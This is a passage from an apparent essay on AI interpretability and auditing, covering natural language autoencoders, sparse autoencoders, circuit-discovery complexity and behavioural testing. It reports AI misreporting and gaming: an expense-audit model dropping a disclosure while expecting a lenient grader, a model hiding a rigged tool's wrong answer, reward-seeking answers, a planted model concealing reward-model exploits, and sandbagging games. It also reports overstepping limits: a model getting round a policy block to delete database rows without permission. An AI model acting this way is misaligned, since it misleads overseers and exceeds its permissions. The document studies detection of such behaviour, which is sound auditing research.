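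Researchers usually score an NLA by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), calculated as it is for SAEs. An NLA that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. NLAs typically score 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and the finished ones in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, joint training raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on sixteen high-end graphics processors.

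A score of 0.71 means that the reconstruction misses 29% of the variation in Gemma's activations. For example, if the activations' average squared distance from their mean were 0.50 (an invented figure), the average error would be 0.145, because 1 − 0.145 / 0.50 = 0.71. As with SAEs, the missing part may be disproportionately important, because a rare concept adds little to the average variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also scale every activation to length 1 before reconstruction, which discards any information the original length encoded.

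Unlike a probe, an NLA does not require anyone to choose a property beforehand. It might also read information that a linear probe could miss because the model does not store it along a single direction. But the verbalizer is itself a large language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could make inferences beyond what the activation contains. They presume that a probe has less capacity to do this because it is a much simpler operation.

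NLAs also take a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so auditors have to sample tokens when a transcript is longer than about ten thousand tokens, because reading every one becomes impractical. In one safety test, sampling fifty tokens per transcript turned up fewer signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested than the model's own written reasoning did. Even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention the suspicion.

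### What the readouts have helped to find

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models and checked whether a reader could use the descriptions to answer questions with known answers. Scores on all five tests rose during training, but sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on one classification test. A language model given the full text would probably score well on all five, so although these tests show that information gets through the NLA, they don't show that an NLA is needed to obtain it.

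Better evidence comes from changing a description and watching what the model does. Opus 4.6, like Haiku before it, completed a couplet about a carrot with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description of the activation before that line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, a house and cheese instead of a rabbit, a habit and carrots. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's real activation. When the added change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, but it indicates that the description captured something the model was using.

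Anthropic first used NLAs on a real problem in the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model wrote in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is unusually good evidence, because the data could have proved the hypothesis wrong.

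In another case from the same audit, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA readouts indicated that it had already worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The readouts also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. That is plausible, but it assumes that earlier readouts would probably have mentioned deception if the model had been planning it.

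### The expense audit and the missing grader

For the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic's automated investigator read a flagged transcript in which an earlier version of the model had to audit expenses. The prompt did not mention grading. One receipt broke several overlapping rules, and charging for each of them would count the receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, the model wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the NLA's readouts included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The final report contained the double-counted total but no note of the overlap.

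Comparing the reasoning with the report is enough to confirm that the note is missing. The proposed motive, that the model left it out because it expected a grader not to mind, comes from the NLA. Anthropic lists tasks represented as graded evaluations among the top categories in its findings, so the expense audit was not an isolated case. But the theme could also recur because the verbalizer tends to produce it.

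An earlier experiment offers some support for this kind of readout. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, computed the resulting change in the activation and applied it to the model. This made odd answers more frequent, and had a stronger effect than a random change. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Anthropic could test the story about the expense audit by making the same kind of edit there and checking whether the missing note returns.

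Another example in the Opus 5 card is even harder to interpret. A policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database, and the model used a workaround without asking for permission. Just beforehand, the readouts suggested that the user had approved the deletion, but the transcript contains no approval. Anthropic takes this to mean that the model had a false belief about the user. That may be right, but NLAs are known to produce details that are not in the transcript, and the readouts would look the same if the verbalizer had invented the approval.

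### Invented detail

Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), calls wrong explanations the method's most important limitation. In the carrot example, the NLA's output quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the text. Such errors are usually close to the right theme. For a text about Korean historical records, the output named a chronicle that the text had not mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about details, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. They advise auditors to read NLA output for its themes and to check important findings by other means.

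Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for several open models. Anyone can try two of the NLAs on Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools. In the platform's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) asked outside researchers for evaluations that are hard to game.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four of the released NLAs. A language model split each description into single claims and checked them against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet a reader who saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An unsupported claim can still be true, because the source text would not support even a correct statement about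 the model's own processing. But many errors were obvious, as when an NLA gave a man three different invented names although the text stated his real one.

Training did not fix this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, a larger share of the descriptions' claims went beyond the text, and badly written passages became more common. But the descriptions also became more specific and carried more usable information. To measure this, they compared the description of a text with the description of a very similar text that had a different answer to some question, such as who lent a book to whom. Early in training, the text's own description made the correct answer roughly two to three times as probable as the other description did. A few hundred training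 steps later, the ratio had risen to between three and eleven.

Another group of researchers tested how far an NLA depends on the guesses in its warm start. They used Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained on 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's own setup. One NLA started from the usual guesses by Claude. For another, they instructed Claude to write statements that were related to the text but false. They then took 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge how many of each NLA's claims were true of the text:

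| | Usual start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| True claims before joint training | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The NLA with the false start got more than 99% of its claims wrong, yet it reconstructed activations almost as well as the other NLA. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. The researchers trained another NLA only on the closing paragraphs of Claude's guesses, which deal with the last token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true words may therefore account for most of the reconstruction accuracy.

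Joint training does remove some errors. When the researchers added the same irrelevant sentence about Carthage to every starting description, it vanished within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Larger NLAs also seem to produce false claims less often. For Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details were true, although its FVE was only 0.61. The figures for Qwen therefore don't show how often the readouts for Opus 5 are wrong, but they do show that a high FVE is no evidence that an NLA's statements are true.

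### Why a false description can score well

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. Similarly, a library catalogue entry with the right shelf mark will lead the librarian to the right book even if its summary is wrong.

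Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this distinction on one released NLA. He used its reconstructor to measure which of several descriptions came closest to the real activation. The NLA's own description came closer than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. He then edited single claims so that they asserted something absent from the conversation. The original came closer than the edited version only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this result is compatible with chance.

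The experiment is small, and Denamganaï treats the NLA's description as the true one. If most claims in that description are already false, it is less surprising that adding another false one makes little difference. He also tested only claims about the conversation, which can be checked against the transcript. Auditors are more interested in what the model plans or intends, which they can't check this way.

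The opposite failure can also occur, with a true statement earning nothing. Lek and colleagues show this with an activation that is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). For an activation and an estimate that both have length 1, the smallest possible average error is

2 − 2 × ‖mean of the remaining possibilities‖.

Without a description, the mean of the four possible activations is (0, 0) and the error is 2. The true description "the activation is horizontal" rules out two of them, but the mean of the remaining two, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), is also (0, 0), so the error is still 2. Training therefore doesn't reward the verbalizer for mentioning this fact. Lek and colleagues changed the training to reward such information. Their version kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

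Dan Mossing, who co-wrote the original NLA paper, also co-wrote *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), which addresses the same weakness but does not discuss the experiment with false starts. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training for NLAs on Qwen3-8B, in which a language model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This substantially raised the accuracy of claims that could be checked against the text. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. More training also made some results worse. After the first 100 steps, the NLAs became less informative about how the model had solved maths problems, even as reconstruction kept improving.

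The added reward covers only part of what auditors need. The judge's instructions assign no reward or penalty to claims it cannot check, including claims about the model's inner state such as "The grader likely won't care." An NLA that became truthful about the text might also become truthful about the model, but this training does not test that directly.

### States that may not go into words

Some of a model's internal states may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to describe its own trigger even when mechanistic methods can detect it. The researchers are uncertain whether an NLA would find safety-relevant information of this kind.

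In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They built a tool, the Jacobian lens, that measures how each activation affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that this identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize". The researchers call this set of representations the J-space. In a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that the J-space lies in a band of intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues compare it to the global workspace, a proposed mechanism in the human brain that makes a small part of brain activity available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing stays automatic and inaccessible.

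If the comparison holds, a model cannot report much of what it computes. Asking the model about itself would miss this part, and so would any tool that detects only what the model could report. A hidden goal that the model uses in deliberate reasoning should then be easier to find than a bias built into its automatic processing.

NLAs may not share this limit, because the verbalizer is trained to read activations and may learn to describe things that the original model can't. Bazzani and Mossing found some evidence for this. They gave Qwen3-8B essays by native speakers of nine languages and asked it to identify each writer's native language. They also asked about the age of bloggers and the period in which old books were written. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. But the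 much stronger Opus 4.8 did better still from the text alone, so an NLA has less to add on such questions for a frontier model.

### Tests with a known answer

Nobody can look up a model's true motives, so researchers also test their tools in auditing games, in which some people plant a problem in a model and others search for it. Marks and colleagues built such a model in 2025, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was first trained on documents about a made-up Oxford study. The study listed 52 errors supposedly made by all reward models, the programs that score answers in post-training. One such error was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

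The investigator, an automated agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, knew that the model was misaligned and had to find the common cause of its odd habits. It succeeded only if its report showed that these habits came from the model's knowledge of documented errors in reward models. In earlier work with automated investigators, success depended on access to the training data. An SAE trained on the planted documents helped, but one trained on other text did not, which suggests that the first SAE helped mainly by letting the investigators search for incriminating documents.

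Without access to the training data, the agent won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. NLAs also helped when the agent could search all of the training data. But when it could search only the pretraining documents, it usually found the fictitious study quickly by itself, and the NLA did not help. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found.

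A win rate of 13% means that about seven out of eight audits miss a problem known to be present. If audits succeeded independently, five of them would have about a 50% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), but someone would still have to work out which report was correct. Every audit in this game examined a misaligned model, so the win rate also doesn't measure how often the same agent would report a problem in a model without one.

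The setup made the task easier in some ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for errors in reward models. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never reward models, which were the answer. An auditor facing an unknown problem would not know which layer to choose. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the planted model, which had already been trained on the documents about the fictitious study. A developer auditing its own model could make such a copy too, but the verbalizer's output may come from that earlier training instead of the activation.

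*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) has stricter rules for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A red team of three or four people prepares the models, some of which do not sandbag, and chooses tests that make detection difficult. A blue team of the same size investigates the models without knowing how they were trained. To win outright, the blue team must put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every model that does it and at 50% or less for every model that doesn't. It must also support each accusation with evidence that a referee finds sufficiently clear.

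Bazzani and Mossing built a test similar to the librarian's problem. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks, such as finding a citation, that it could not complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which the model reliably invented the missing information without admitting it, then checked whether the NLA's descriptions identified the information as fake. On transcripts without any invention, only about 1% of descriptions wrongly identified information as fake. The results varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs, but they suggest that a readout describing something as fabricated deserves attention.

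NLAs did less well at identifying causes. In another test, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, and the NLA's descriptions had to show whether the hint caused a wrong answer or the model would have made the same mistake without it. None of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements to the NLA raised the score much. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who asked whether interpretability tools help predict if a change in the prompt will change a model's answer. Several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript. The expense audit's explanation is also a claim about cause, and it is right only if the model would have included the note had it not expected a lenient grader.

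### How far planted problems resemble natural ones

Designers of auditing games try to keep a planted problem from being too obvious. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of tests on models with hidden behaviours, uses a second model to rewrite answers, with instructions to remove even indirect references to the tested model's "quirk" and to prefer a generic answer over a revealing one. This produces a model that hides one clearly defined behaviour very consistently. A problem that arises by accident in ordinary training may be less well hidden but also much less clearly defined.

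The model in the Haiku game had dozens of strange habits with a single cause, and the planted documents described that cause in plain English, so there was a ready-made phrase for the NLA to find. In successful audits, the agent typically got the model to show one of its habits and then found descriptions of it as an instance of "known reward model biases". A problem that arises naturally may have several causes, and the training data may contain no name for any of them. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and says it interprets the results cautiously.

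An NLA helped researchers find the cause of the language switching in Opus 4.6, which they were eventually able to confirm. Because the problem arose naturally, this case shows that an NLA can help outside a game, which no win rate in a game can establish. But the symptom was obvious, since the model was answering English questions in Russian. An auditor looking for a hidden problem would have to find the symptom as well as the cause.

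## Are the limits of mechanistic explanation practical or fundamental?

Investigators using an NLA missed the planted problem in about seven of eight audits, and attribution graphs gave researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Better tools may improve both results, but how much they can help depends on why the current ones fail.

Explaining a model mechanistically takes a great deal of labour and computing, and some of the searches involved may take impossibly long on any computer. There is also no independent record of the true mechanism against which to check a proposed explanation, and several explanations may fit the same model equally well. The labour and computing required and most of the long searches are practical limits, because unlimited computing power would largely remove them. Even then, an engineer might have two explanations that fit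 and no way to choose between them.

### Cost and the missing answer key

A person needs a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words, and a single SAE can have millions of features. Researchers therefore leave most of the labelling to language models. A model reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation, and researchers score the explanation by how well a model can use it to predict where the feature is active. This replaces a shortage of labour with a computing cost, which is a practical problem. But researchers then have to rely on the score because they have no known correct explanations to check against.

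In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested such scores on networks that had learned nothing. They took models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models, and made several versions of each. In one version, they replaced every parameter with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained values. As a control, they kept the trained parameters but gave each token a new random vector each time it appeared, which left almost no consistent patterns to find.

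They trained SAEs on all the versions, sampled 100 features from each SAE and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to generate an explanation of each feature. They then gave the model passages with some tokens marked, and it used the explanation to predict whether the marks were where the feature was active. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

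For the largest model in the study, features from the trained and randomised versions scored about the same, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models, where features from the randomised versions scored relatively low.

A random network starts from the same vector whenever the word "footnote" occurs, and its random calculations will usually turn that vector into something different from the result for "river". An SAE can pick up the difference, and "the word *footnote*" is then an accurate label for the feature, even though the network can't have learned what a footnote is. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure already present in text in roughly this way, though they leave the cause open.

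The one difference they found was that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while features in the randomised models responded to one or a few tokens at every depth.

The experiment therefore shows that a high average score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, but it doesn't show that the features of trained models are artefacts. Researchers can correct for this by also scoring a randomised copy of the model, which Heap and colleagues recommend as routine. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also examines whether SAEs beat random baselines. Interventions provide even better evidence. When researchers replaced Texas features with California features, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento", which showed that these features affected the model's answer. Labels alone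 could not have shown this. But interventions take more work than automated scores, so the lack of an answer key also makes explanations harder to check.

### When several explanations fit

In a hypothetical network, two neurons each respond to a request for an obscure source, and either one alone can trigger an invented citation. An engineer who switches off everything except the first neuron and its connections still gets the invented citation, and concludes that she has found the circuit. A colleague who keeps only the second neuron concludes the same about a different circuit. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour, but repairing only one would leave the problem in place.

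Even when engineers agree on the circuit, they may disagree about what it computes. Suppose a neuron is active only when two earlier neurons are both active. If "active" means yes, the neuron computes AND, because its output is yes only when both inputs are yes. If "active" means no, the same neuron computes OR, because its output is no only when both inputs are no. The meaning of the network's inputs and outputs is fixed from outside, but researchers have to infer what the activity in between means.

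Some researchers find a circuit first and then ask what it computes. Others write down an algorithm first and then look for a part of the network that matches it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that the second approach can't discover an algorithm nobody thought to write down. The paper also says researchers can find different circuits for the same language model behaviour, depending on how they carry out the analysis, and calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

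SAEs have a similar problem. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions. Suppose a model represents journal titles with the direction (1, 0) and volume numbers with (0, 1), and the two always appear together at strength 1. The activation is then (1, 1). An SAE with two separate features can rebuild it exactly, with strengths that add up to 2. But so can an SAE with a single merged feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71), at a strength of only 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the merged feature, although the model may treat the two concepts separately elsewhere. A researcher could detect the merger with texts that mention a journal without a volume number, but only if she already suspects it.

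Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much such choices vary in practice. They trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting values.

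Since the features of an SAE come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair the features of the two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner when matched by encoder direction as when matched by decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times (an angle of about 45 degrees or less). Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, the figure was 30%.

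Some of the features without a close partner were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to single characters or short strings inside longer words, often in other languages. Someone studying how the model handles legal citations would have found a relevant feature in one SAE and missed it in the other.

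Each SAE might be finding part of a much longer list of features, so the differences between SAEs don't prove that the model has no true set. If all the features came from one fixed list, the share of an SAE's features found in no other SAE should eventually fall to nearly zero as more SAEs are added. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on the small model, bringing the total to nine, and about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the others. The share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the curve that fitted best levelled off above zero. Some of the leftover features may be noise, however, since features found in fewer SAEs had lower scores on average. Nine SAEs on one small model are also not enough to show where the curve ends.

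The result also depends on how researchers train the SAEs. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty shared more features than those that keep only the *k* largest strengths. Earlier work on GPT-2, which used the older penalty and smaller dictionaries, had found that more than 90% of features were shared. But overlap doesn't prove that the features are right, because every SAE in the journals example could learn the same merged feature.

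Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. More computing power alone would not remove this limit, because researchers would still have to decide what makes one division better than another. They can narrow the choice by testing divisions with interventions and new kinds of text. That may be enough for many purposes, since an engineer could use either of two explanations that make the same predictions about every repair she might try.

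### How hard it is to find a circuit

With free computing, an engineer could find the smallest circuit for a behaviour by trying every set of neurons. With real computers she can't, because a network of just 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ such sets, or about 10³⁰. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a cleverer method could avoid this search. One of the problems they studied is, for a network *M*, an input *x* and a size limit *u*:

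find a circuit *C* of at most *u* neurons such that *C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*), or report that there is none.

An engineer can easily check a proposed circuit by switching off the other neurons and running the network once. Finding the circuit is much harder. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard, so unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

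The difficulty remains even for networks with few layers. For many of these problems, it also remains if an approximate answer is enough, such as a circuit guaranteed to have at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest one.

A general claim about a model, unlike a claim about a single known input, needs a circuit that matches the model on every input. Even checking a proposed circuit can then take too long. A network with only 50 yes-or-no inputs has about 10¹⁵ possible input combinations, and a circuit that matches the network on a few thousand of them may still fail on others.

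However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It means that every fast method fails on some networks, but those may not be the ones people train. Programs routinely solve large scheduling problems, which are also NP-hard in general, because real schedules have structure that the worst cases lack. Training may give networks helpful structure too, and developers can encourage it, as OpenAI did with its weight-sparse models.

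Adolfi and colleagues defend starting from the worst case because little is known about which interpretability problems are easy. They also think experiments support this, since existing methods often disagree with each other or return circuits that don't match the model. But those failures could have other causes, such as the redundant neurons described above. The proofs also cover only multi-layer perceptrons, which are one component of a language model.

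Engineers can also look for a less demanding kind of circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal and show is feasible to find. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it, but it may also contain many that aren't needed. To find one, an engineer can put the neurons in any order and imagine removing them one at a time. The full network works and the empty one does not, so at some step a working circuit must break. She tests the circuit left at the halfway point, keeps the half of the sequence in which the break must occur, and repeats. For a million neurons this takes about twenty tests. The resulting circuit might be far too large to read, but she will know one neuron whose removal breaks it. Other researchers are looking for methods with provable guarantees, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers automated circuit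 discovery of this kind.

### Rice's theorem and agents

A theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953 seems to set a more fundamental limit. It applies to programs that can run for any length of time with unlimited memory. Rice proved that if some of these programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what they compute, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

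The theorem does not apply to a forward pass, the single run through a model's layers that produces the probabilities for the next token. A forward pass has a fixed number of steps, and because the length of the input is limited, the number of possible inputs is finite. Someone with enough time could settle any question about the model's outputs by running it on every input. This is infeasible only because it would take far too much computation.

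Agents are different because software can run a model in a loop and let it read and write files, so the number of steps may have no limit. With unlimited storage and a model that reliably follows the right rules, such a system could carry out any computation that a computer can. No general method could then determine, for every research agent, whether it will ever put an invented citation in its notes, just as none can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever reach a certain line.

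The theorem still allows proofs about particular agents. Real storage is also finite, and if a developer caps the number of steps and the size of the files, the question becomes decidable again, though answering it would still take a great deal of computation. Rice's theorem also concerns what a system computes rather than how, so it limits predictions and guarantees more directly than explanations.

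### The case for ambition

None of these results rules out a much better understanding of models, and researchers disagree about how much to expect. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that SAEs would list every feature in a model. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads interpretability work there, suggested in 2023 that such a list might make it possible to check that "a model will never lie". That guarantee would require a nearly complete list.

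In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a more modest target for interpretability, to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Meeting that target doesn't require a complete or unique explanation. A feature that is active whenever a model invents a citation would be useful even if another SAE divided up the concept differently.

There are good reasons to take seriously the target of detecting most problems. Researchers can record every activation in a model, change any of them and rerun the model as often as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. In 2022 they studied superposition in tiny networks, and by 2026 they were using an NLA to help trace a fault in a commercial model to its training data. But without access to the training data, investigators using an NLA still missed the planted problem in most audits of Haiku.

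### The case for pragmatism

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up near-complete reverse engineering as its main aim. The team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this still feels "far out of reach". It now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests with a clear result that should improve only if the research is approaching its real goal.

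The team bases this partly on its own experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 working on them and improved measures such as reconstruction error, but it couldn't say how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It learned far more from tasks with a definite outcome, such as detecting harmful intent, where SAEs performed worse than a simple probe.

The main example of success in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a post from the DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda, is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They got this result without explaining the whole model, and according to the post, their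 simple method worked better than more complex ones.

Nanda told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that he now regards interpretability as one useful tool among many. Wiblin summed up Nanda's view of the most ambitious version as "probably dead". The case for combining several imperfect tools is partly arithmetic. If three independent checks miss 50%, 40% and 30% of problems, only 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6% of problems get past all three. But if the checks tend to fail on the same problems, as many as 30% could get through. Interpretability therefore adds most where it fails on different problems from behavioural tests.

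Critics of the pivot doubt that researchers can choose good proxy tasks in advance. One commenter on the post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them, and pursuing only plans that would work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum essay, also objects to judging interpretability by results on chosen safety tasks. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small improvements. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that ambitious work might succeed with time and investment, and does not call for it to stop. The team hasn't abandoned the tools either, since Google DeepMind released its largest open collection of them in December 2025.

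### The case against working from the bottom up

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the bottom-up approach of understanding a model by first identifying its smallest parts. The best argument for their view is that a large model may not have a short description at that level. If an answer depends on thousands of weak influences, a readable explanation must leave out some that matter, and a complete one is hardly easier to read than the model's parameters. Researchers could instead start from the top, with patterns across a whole layer that correspond to honesty or harmful intent.

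The simple probe that beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent fits this view. A sceptic who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in machine learning safety commented under DeepMind's post that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". But the Dallas experiments found a readable mechanism in a commercial model, Haiku, and a top-down probe would not have shown that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. It is unclear how many of the behaviours that matter for safety have mechanisms as simple as that one.

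### What would settle the dispute

Auditing games are a fair test of Amodei's target if researchers choose their tools beforehand and some of the models have nothing wrong with them. If investigators found most of the planted problems in frontier models with few false positives, and later did as well with problems that arose naturally, it would be hard to call the target unrealistic. The older hope of listing every feature would need different evidence. Dictionaries trained from different random seeds would have to contain the same features, and the overlap would have to increase as dictionaries grow, but Paulo and Belrose found that it decreases.

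The pragmatists would be right if interpretability kept catching problems that other checks miss while the share of each model that anyone can explain hardly grew. If researchers put much more money into circuits and dictionaries, and probes and other top-down tools still matched them on every useful task, that would favour Hendrycks and Hiscott.

The results from 2026 are mixed. NLAs helped with a real audit, but their descriptions contain many false claims. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), from October, finds that the functional behaviour of SAEs does not guarantee reproducible features, so the problem of seeds remains. Nanda and his team, who changed their minds more clearly than anyone else in the dispute, did so before these results. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing "is starting to get really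 hard" and that keeping up will take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). His remark is evidence that auditors need better tools, but not that interpretability can supply them.

Even a purely practical obstacle matters if models improve faster than the methods for studying them. Tech Xplore's *Human understanding of AI can’t keep up with its advancement, researchers say* (2026) describes an editorial in *Science* by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL. They warn that AI is beginning to advance faster than people's understanding of it, while AI systems are getting better at modelling human behaviour. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same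 error. If Horvitz and West are right, a developer may have to release each new model before anyone has explained the previous one, and will have to rely mostly on behavioural tests.

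## What can behavioural testing show, and what must it leave untested?

In a behavioural test, testers give a model an input, record what it does, and have a person or a program judge the result. They don't need to understand the model's internal workings. A librarian who finds one invented citation has shown that a model can invent them, but it is much harder for her to show that this happens too rarely to matter, because her tests cover only a tiny part of what library users will ask.

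### More inputs than anyone can try

Most of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens are gibberish, but even the rest are too many to test. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ prompts, and a program that tested a million per second would take about three million years to get through them.

Real inputs are also much longer. Besides the conversation, they can include instructions from the company that runs the service and notes from earlier conversations. When a model works as an agent, its inputs also include the results of its own actions, such as files, web pages and error messages. An agent that takes fifty steps, with ten sensible choices at each, has 10⁵⁰ possible paths through a single task. The same prompt can also produce different answers, so one run does not show everything the model might do with it.

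Testers therefore have to work with a sample, and a sample supports statistical claims about the inputs it represents.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the librarian gives the model 1,000 requests for sources, checks every reference and finds that all of them exist. Let *p* be the unknown probability that the model invents a citation on a request. The probability that it passes *n* independent requests without inventing anything is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on *p*, she looks for the value at which a clean run would be so unlikely, say 5%, that she can reasonably rule out anything higher:

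(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the failure rate after *n* clean trials is at most about 3/*n*. For a service with 10 million uses a day, the rule gives these bounds:

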